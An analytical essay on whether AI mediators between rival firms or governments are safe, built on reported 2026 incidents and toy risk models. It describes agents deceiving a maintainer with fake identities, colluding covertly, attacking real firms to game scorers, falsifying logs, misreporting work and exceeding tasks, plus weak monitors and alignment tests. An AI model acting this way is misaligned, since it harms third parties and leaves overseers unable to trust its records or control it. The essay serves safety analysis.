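In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times in total, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a project maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

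The agent needed a person's consent and tried to get it by deception, which is close to what people fear from an AI mediator. An AI mediating between two companies in separate rooms could invent an independent expert who endorsed its draft. Neither company could easily check the claim without breaking the confidentiality of the talks.

The conditions were unusual, however. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. Nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

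Mythos 5 seems to account for nine of the ten runs, which is 21% of its 43. That percentage isn't a reliable rate because the nine runs aren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left for them.

Anthropic's own review gives a very different rate, about one in 47,000. The company checked 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The agents in most of those runs presumably had no internet access, so this rate may mainly measure how often somebody set up a test incorrectly. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often a mediator would deceive people.

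The three Anthropic models also behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 recognised this too, but then reasoned its way back to treating the target as a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, stopped without being told to, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

### Agents that helped one another

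In another set of hacking tests that July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company could redact non-public information.

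The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group, and they tended to help their peers.

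Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents had little time left, recruiters pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments.

If AI mediators treated one another as peers in this way, they could breach confidentiality in many disputes. A stuck mediator might ask its copies what had worked on the same company in other talks. The copies could share the answer even if their only aim was to get a deal signed.

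The incident also makes an AI mediator's logs look less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they studied showed clear interest in tampering with them. They also found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An auditor who reran a mediation from a falsified log could start from the wrong facts.

On the other hand, the agents' stated reason for tampering was always to fool the scorer, not people. They made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which is partly how the investigators learned their motives. A system hiding a long-term plan from humans would have had good reason to disguise what it wrote. Still, one investigator, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence (2026), called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one.

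### The model that OpenAI withheld

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

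Suppose company A asks its mediator to raise an objection with company B, and the mediator falsely reports that B considered and rejected it. A might then drop a reasonable objection that B never heard.

OpenAI may find this fault difficult to correct without making the model less useful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its limits. Mediators likewise have to keep going when talks stall but accept that some questions aren't theirs to decide.

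AISI found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated tests, the model carried out an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*). The model sometimes continued even after testers told it that anything not on their list was out of bounds, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of July's incidents but probably not all. The tests left out OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

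This trend is a reason to doubt that newer models will automatically respect their limits better, although Anthropic's prototype did better than the company's older models. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which is somewhat reassuring.

Agents have also breached confidentiality in a more ordinary way. OpenAI found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. An agent that posted a company's training plans online could end the talks, even if it had no hidden aim.

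### What a "low" risk rating is worth

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document published in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as low. The rating deserves some weight because a developer can test its own model more thoroughly than outsiders can, but how much depends on how often a misaligned model would pass the same tests.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time. A pass reduces the chance of misalignment to about 5.5% if a misaligned model would pass half the time, but only to about 9.5% if it would pass 90% of the time.

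The second case may be closer to the truth. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish companies' working models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Human oversight of real use is also limited. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

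A developer could also rate a model's risk as low because its current uses give it few chances to do lasting harm, even if its aims are uncertain. That rating wouldn't apply if the same model became a mediator with access to two companies' secrets and control over their data centres.

### From hacking tests to the negotiating table

The incidents are good evidence that current AI systems sometimes deceive people, exceed their authority and coordinate with one another when this helps them complete a task, but much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over. The published accounts describe agents breaking into other people's systems to pass tests, not planning to keep power afterwards. An agent that kept collecting access after it had passed, or concealed the same aim across unrelated tasks, would be more worrying.

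The agents' instructions probably mattered as well. Hacking a real target is a small step for a system just told to hack a practice one, but a mediator told to treat both sides fairly would have to depart much further from its instructions to do so.

But mediators can also face impossible tasks, like the dispute in which company B's leaders demanded more than company A would agree to give. A mediator trained to get deals signed would be in much the same position as the OpenAI agents whose tasks had no permitted solution. It could either report failure or lie to B. About half of the jersey disputes ended without a deal, so this situation could be common.

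The maintainer saw through the fake identities, so the agent was not yet an effective schemer. But its attempt makes it harder to assume that any useful mediator would be too weak to scheme. The attempt failed partly because the project's code was open to outsiders and the maintainer had no reason to rush. A confidential mediation may have no outsider to notice a deception, and the parties may badly want the deal.

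AI systems also have routes to power that don't involve mediation. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned about agents that do research inside AI companies. As of November 2026, AI agents wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and in August they led 26% of its AI research and development. A misaligned agent in that position could sabotage safety tests or influence the training of its successor.

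In the toy calculation, this would raise *s*, the chance that a misaligned system succeeds without any special role. If *s* were 70% instead of 50%, and AI mediators still cut *m* from 20% to 16%, promoting them would reduce the total risk as long as the opening was below about 58%, instead of 25%. The threshold is higher because a mediator's role can add less when AI systems already have more power.

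An AI mediating between two rival companies could still do harm, because it could learn secrets and influence decisions at both, which an agent inside one company can't easily do. If a misaligned model both mediated and did research at one of the companies, it could use each position to strengthen the other.

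## Which deployment conditions tip the balance

The toy calculation put everything dangerous about a mediator's position into one number, the opening, and assumed that the misaligned system always got the job. In practice, the people who deploy a mediator can influence how likely it is to be misaligned, how much harm it could do and how many good deals it finds. A slightly fuller model keeps these apart:

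risk with AI mediation = (1 − *q*) × *p* × (1 − *g*) + *q* × *t*.

Here *p* is the risk of an AI takeover without AI mediation, and *g* is the share of that risk that the mediator's agreements remove. Similarly, *q* is the chance that the mediator is misaligned and able to exploit its role, and *t* is the risk of a takeover in that case. All inputs below are invented.

Suppose *p* is 6%, *g* is 15% and *t* is 50%. With *q* at 0.5%, AI mediation lowers the total risk from 6% to 5.3%. With *q* at 5%, it raises the risk to 7.3%. The break-even point is

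*q* = *p* × *g* / (*t* − *p* × (1 − *g*)) = 0.009 / 0.449 ≈ 2%.

The break-even point is this low because a good mediator removes less than one percentage point of risk, while a misaligned one adds 44. Limiting the damage a misaligned mediator can do therefore raises the break-even point a lot, to about 18% if *t* is only 10%. A less useful mediator lowers it, to about 0.7% if *t* stays at 50% and *g* falls to 5%.

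The model leaves out a misaligned system's other routes to power, such as writing a company's code. Only the takeover risk that the mediator role adds to those routes should count against it. If *b* is the chance that the misaligned system would take over without the role, and *p* already includes this risk, the break-even point is *p* × *g* / (*t* − *b* × (1 − *g*)). With *b* at 30%, the break-even point rises from 2% to about 3.7%.

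### Careful and careless mediators

With a careful design that has *q* at 2%, the risk is 6%, the same as with no AI mediator. But if the alternative is a careless design with *q* at 5%, the careful one lowers the risk by about 1.3 percentage points. The argument that somebody will build AI mediators anyway is strongest in this case.

But promoting careful mediators may also legitimise careless ones. Suppose that without promotion there is a 30% chance that the parties use a careless mediator and a 70% chance that they use none. If the promoted design has a *q* of 2%, promotion helps only if it lowers the chance of a careless mediator below 30%. If the promoted design has a *q* of 0.5%, promotion helps as long as that chance stays below about 53%.

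Users may not be able to tell the two apart, since participants in the charity experiment preferred the AI systems that seem to have steered them. So promoters should worry about imitators unless they can get *q* well below the break-even point, which would give them much more room for error.

### A model no stronger than the job needs

A weaker model should lower *q*, because it is less able to exploit its role even if it is misaligned. Some of a mediator's work doesn't need a strong model. Bergen and Kraus tested a system that ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model when they published. The system asked students about their preferences without suggesting solutions, then wrote a report for a human mediator to use in the talks.

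Judging whether somebody has kept an agreement can be harder. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to check whether coloured networks obeyed the rule that no two connected points may share a colour. Its answers were right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct, but it approved only 14% of the valid ones, so a monitor with a similar error rate would wrongly accuse many companies that had kept their agreements.

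Newer small models would surely do better. Shumailov and colleagues also noticed that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself. A weak mediator could therefore turn a clause into a short program that both companies read before anyone runs it. This would work for a limit on the number of running chips, but probably not for a ban on "dangerous" research.

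A weak mediator may also fail to understand what stronger delegates are doing, a concern raised about old models in the forum exchange on Forethought's sketches. If the delegates are misaligned, a low *q* for the mediator does not mean the arrangement is safe.

### Different models for the mediator and the delegates

If the mediator and both delegates run on one model, all three could share the same hidden aim. Using different models should lower *t*, since the delegates might then object to what a misaligned mediator does. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of being misaligned. The chance that the mediator and a particular delegate are both misaligned is 0.04% if the two faults are independent, and 2% if they always occur together.

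Models from different companies seem to be less independent than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from different companies agreed on wrong answers only slightly less often than models from the same company, by 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on another, after allowing for accuracy and some other features. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so a strong mediator and strong delegates might be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

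Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, although some answers may have been in the training data.

It's less clear how much of this agreement is excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the answer depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Some questions are hard, and many models will get them wrong for the same reason many people would.

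All of this research is about mistakes, and two models with the same blind spots might still have different goals. The evidence is good enough to reject the 0.04% figure, but not to estimate how close the true figure is to 2%. Using different models is still cheap and worth doing, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the other conditions.

### Comparing several models' proposals

The two AI companies could ask several models for a draft and compare the results. This would mainly lower *t*, because a mediator couldn't skew the terms very far without its draft standing out.

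Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competing misaligned advisers can serve a user about as well as one aligned adviser would, provided that some weighted mix of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's own. They give the example of a doctor consulting AI systems that all promote good treatment but each favour a different company's drugs. The biases cancel out if every relevant drug company has a system in the market.

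That condition shows where comparison would fail. Let *F* be the value of a fair treaty, *L* a bias towards company A, and *K* a preference for making AI monitoring permanent. Suppose the aims of two mediators are

*F* + *L* + *K* and *F* − *L* + *K*.

Their average is *F* + *K*, which removes the bias towards company A but keeps the preference for permanent monitoring. No other weighting would remove that preference without also changing the weight on fairness. Comparing mediators therefore protects better against mediators that favour different companies than against misaligned mediators that all want more authority for AI systems.

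Collina and colleagues tested their condition partly by rewording one prompt 100 times and asking a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each version. The best mix of these versions matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than any single version did. But rewordings probably err in different directions, which makes the condition easier to meet. The theory also assumes that the advisers compete, but AI systems may help one another instead, as OpenAI's agents showed in July.

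Using more models also increases the risk that a misaligned one sees the companies' secrets. If three models each have an independent 2% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 5.9%. The companies can reduce this risk by showing the extra models only the draft and their scores for each issue, and withholding the training plans.

### Limited custody of secrets

Limiting what a mediator sees or how long it remembers lowers *t*, because the mediator has less information to exploit. It may also raise *g*, because companies will disclose more to a system that can't pass the information on. Few other conditions could improve both.

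In some cases the parties can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. But cryptography works best on tasks that people can define exactly, and comparing two long training plans isn't one of them. Running a language model under encryption is possible but extremely slow. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put the time at hundreds of seconds per token, which is a word or part of a word. At 300 seconds per token, a 400-token draft would take about 33 hours. That is far too slow for a chatbot but might be acceptable for a treaty if the system didn't also have to read thousands of pages.

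Shumailov and colleagues propose a faster alternative called a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. They submit their secrets to a sealed system, which runs the model, releases only a permitted output and keeps nothing. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely. The model processes the business's code and databases but can output only "yes" or "no".

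The two AI companies could use the same design to ask whether any pause of three to six months would satisfy both of their confidential positions. A misaligned model could give the wrong answer, but it couldn't flatter anyone, invent an expert or slip in a clause. However, twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, so a long enough series of questions would let the model shape the deal.

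Wiping the system's memory after each use would also stop it from carrying secrets from one dispute to the next or accumulating information about a company over several years. But the model could still recognise an important treaty when it read one, and misbehave only then.

In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues said that all the properties their design needs were only partly achievable. An attacker might learn secrets from the system's timing or power use. Some graphics chips that run large models could have their memory reliably cleared only by being switched off. The design also assumes that the model is trustworthy, and nobody can prove how a model will behave with the rigour mathematicians use to prove a code secure.

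Duddu and He have since built a version with small models in secure hardware. One model answers the question, and a model from a different developer checks the answer for secrets and rewrites it if it finds any. The system also pads every answer to the same length so that an observer can't learn anything from how long the answer took. Duddu and He report that almost nothing leaked, even when attackers designed their questions to extract secrets, and that the models lost less than six percentage points on unrelated tests.

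This is encouraging, but the test was much easier than a treaty would be. The "secrets" were mostly names and similar details that software had picked out of public text. Duddu and He also used one model, Qwen3-8B, both to check answers for hints and to score how many hints got through, so the scoring might have missed the same hints as the check.

### No power to execute

Taking away the mediator's power to carry out agreements is probably the best way to lower *t*. A mediator that can only write drafts has to keep misleading people until they act on its behalf, whereas one that can shut off both companies' data centres may need only one opportunity.

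But some deals would fail without automatic enforcement. Suppose removing the power cuts *g* from 15% to 10% and *t* from 50% to 10%. The break-even point then rises from 2% to about 13%. Even if *g* fell to 5%, the break-even point would be 7%. So with these numbers, removing the power is worth it even if most of the benefit is lost, because most of the danger goes too.

The companies may not have to give up much, because enforcement rarely needs intelligence. They could let two officials with separate keys, or a simple timer, control the switch while the AI mediator does the drafting.

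The condition can fail in two ways. An AI system may take powers that nobody gave it, as the agents did when they broke into real organisations during hacking tests. Or the officials with keys may turn them whenever the mediator recommends it, particularly if the treaty gives them only an hour to decide, and the mediator would then in effect have the power to execute.

### Ratification by people with independent advice

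The right to refuse a deal is useful only if the parties understand its terms. Independent lawyers and engineers could lower *t* by finding the harmful clause in a draft.

Suppose a company's adviser would catch a dangerous clause half the time, which cuts *t* from 50% to 25%. The break-even point then rises from 2% to about 4.5%. A second adviser who independently catches half of what the first missed would cut *t* to 12.5% and raise the break-even point to about 12%. But if both advisers ask the same AI model to summarise a 900-page treaty, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

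People also get tired, and they may trust a summary that leaves out what matters. Bergen and Kraus list over-reliance on the system's reports as a foreseeable risk of their tool, because a report could misrepresent what a party wants. They therefore plan to have a human mediator review each report before the talks. Letting the party read it would be safer still, since the party knows best what it wants.

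Good advisers will probably notice a clause that makes the mediator a permanent monitor, but even they may miss a slightly loose definition of "training run", because an honest mediator's drafts contain loose definitions too. Ratification therefore protects better against a sudden grab for power than against many small concessions.

### Logs and outside audit

Auditors can lower *q* by rejecting a suspicious model before anyone uses it, and lower *t* by catching one early in the talks. Both checks depend on records that the mediator can't change.

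Duddu and He's system partly solves this problem. After each step, secure hardware signs a digital fingerprint of the model, its inputs and its output. If anyone edits the record afterwards, it no longer matches the fingerprint, and an outside regulator can check this without seeing the secrets. This would have exposed any falsifications that OpenAI's agents made after the hardware had signed. But the mediator could still send a dishonest message, because the signature only proves that the mediator sent it.

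Auditors also need to look for patterns across whole conversations. Bergen and Kraus recommend this even though their AI critic rejected 22% of the mediator's messages after they made it stricter. For the two AI companies, an auditor might count how often each side's proposal came first in a summary, or how often the mediator pressed each side to give way.

Since nobody has time to read every log, the auditor may also be an AI system. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The auditor should therefore come from a different developer than the mediator, and people should test it on conversations in which they know the mediator was biased.

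Outside audit conflicts with limited custody, because the auditor needs to see what the mediator saw. Shumailov and colleagues suggest letting a public model inspect private code from inside the sealed system and report only whether it found a problem. They call the result a soft guarantee. It's better than no audit, but people would have to trust one AI system's judgement of another.

### A usable exit

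Being able to remove the mediator lowers *t* directly, but a formal right to dismiss it isn't enough. If nobody else knows how to run the inspections, two companies that dismiss their mediator also lose the treaty, so they may keep a mediator they no longer trust.

It helps if the companies can drop the mediator without ending the deal. They could give the mediator a fixed term, have a replacement from another developer ready, and agree that the pause continues during the switch. They could also run the treaty without the mediator for one week each year. If that week goes badly, they will know that they can't yet manage without the mediator, and will still have time to fix that.

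An easy exit could also lower *g*, because it would give a company that regrets the pause an excuse to leave, like the one Croatia had for leaving its border arbitration. That excuse is much less useful if the pause stays in force after the mediator is removed.

The option to replace the mediator could also fail because a company that asks to use it may look as if it has something to hide. A fixed term avoids this problem, because the mediator leaves on schedule without either company having to ask.

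### Low stakes first

Starting with small disputes lets people find ordinary faults while mistakes do little harm, and it provides some limited evidence about *q*. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a mediator is misaligned, and that half of misaligned mediators would misbehave even in small disputes while the other half would wait for a bigger opportunity. However many small disputes the mediator handles fairly, *q* never falls below about 1%, because a perfect record rules out only the kind that would misbehave in small disputes.

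A good record also makes people trust the mediator more, and they may relax the other conditions just as the stakes rise. The record supports letting the mediator handle slightly larger disputes, but it gives little reason to grant a new power, such as executing agreements. If people granted that power after 10,000 fair refunds, they could raise *t* from 10% to 50% because of evidence that only halved *q*.

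### A dispute over a cancelled flight

Suppose an AI mediator proposes a sum to settle a dispute between a passenger and an airline over compensation for a cancelled flight. The agreement does nothing to slow an AI race, so *g* is practically zero and, in the model, the mediator can't reduce takeover risk. Its benefits are cheaper and faster settlements. The deployment conditions should keep the added risk negligible and protect the passenger.

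Most of the conditions are easy to meet here. A small model is enough, the mediator needs few secrets, and both sides can still go to court. The European Union's new directive on consumer disputes (2025/2647) also makes two of the safeguards law. Dispute bodies must tell consumers in advance if they use automated means to make decisions, according to a European Parliament summary. Both sides also have the right to a review by a person, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws.

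The review covers the outcome of the procedure, according to the wording quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU Journal*, so the reviewer can presumably change the sum and not just confirm that the system followed its steps. But the reviewer comes from the dispute body itself, according to Conventus Law, and may be reluctant to criticise a system that saves the body money. Passengers also have to ask for the review, and few will if the offer is only slightly too low. It's unclear whether the rule covers a mediator that only suggests terms.

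The danger to society comes from the very large number of consumer disputes. If one model handles a million of them, its developer gets a million conversations that could help train a model to persuade people. The dispute body could require the developer to delete the conversations, and divide the cases among models from several developers. It could also publish each model's average settlements, so that outsiders can detect a bias that no single consumer would notice. With these measures, I expect consumer mediation to add very little to takeover risk, though the trust it creates could still do harm elsewhere.

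### A US–China agreement on AI

The other extreme is an agreement between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next meeting by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes American and Chinese statements that describe the same deal in slightly different words. The White House's refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and China's refers to "AI incidents". Everyone understood this difference, but an AI mediator that drafted a treaty in both languages could create one that nobody noticed. Each government would need its own translators to compare the two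 texts.

The next task is to decide which incidents require a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests notifying the other country when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Agents that broke into a foreign company's servers and falsified their logs would trigger a warning under Triolo's rule, but might not under a rule based on harm. A misaligned mediator would have good reason to prefer the harm-based rule, because early signs of misalignment could go unreported.

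This is a reasonable place to try a very limited AI mediator. Each government could privately mark which of 200 imaginary incidents it would be willing to report and which it would want to hear about. A simple program could then list the incidents on which both agree. The AI would only write the incident descriptions and suggest a rule that fits the list, and officials on both sides could check the rule against all 200 incidents. If the rule turned out to be bad, they could change it at the next meeting.

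A pause in AI development would be much harder, because it involves secrets that neither government would show the other. Triolo says that even the incident channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The sealed systems described above are a natural way to protect such information, but Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the hardware maker. China is unlikely to trust their examples, Intel and Nvidia, because both are American companies.

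Shumailov and colleagues imagine one way around this. Engineers could build an openly published model directly into a chip, X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, and then run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Inspectors from both countries could do this together. It's only a thought experiment, and publishing the model would let each side practise manipulating it at home. But neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

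The table compares three designs for a mediator of such a pause, with *p* at 6% throughout. It gives the risk for both a low and a high *q* because nobody knows how likely the mediator is to be misaligned.

| Design | *g* | *t* | Risk if *q* is 2% | Risk if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees all secrets, drafts and enforces | 15% | 50% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
| Drafts only, and people with independent advice ratify | 10% | 10% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
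| Answers yes-or-no questions in a sealed system | 3% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The mediator with full powers is no better than no AI mediator even when *q* is low, and it's disastrous when *q* is high. The drafting mediator is the best of the three if *q* is 2%, but it does slightly more harm than good at 20%. The sealed system offers only a small benefit, but it's safe even without knowing much about the model's aims.

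These results depend on the invented inputs, and *g* may be the most optimistic of them. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most that the current relationship allows. If *g* were 1%, a drafting mediator would break even at a *q* of only about 1.5%, so its promoters would first need some reason to think a deal was possible.
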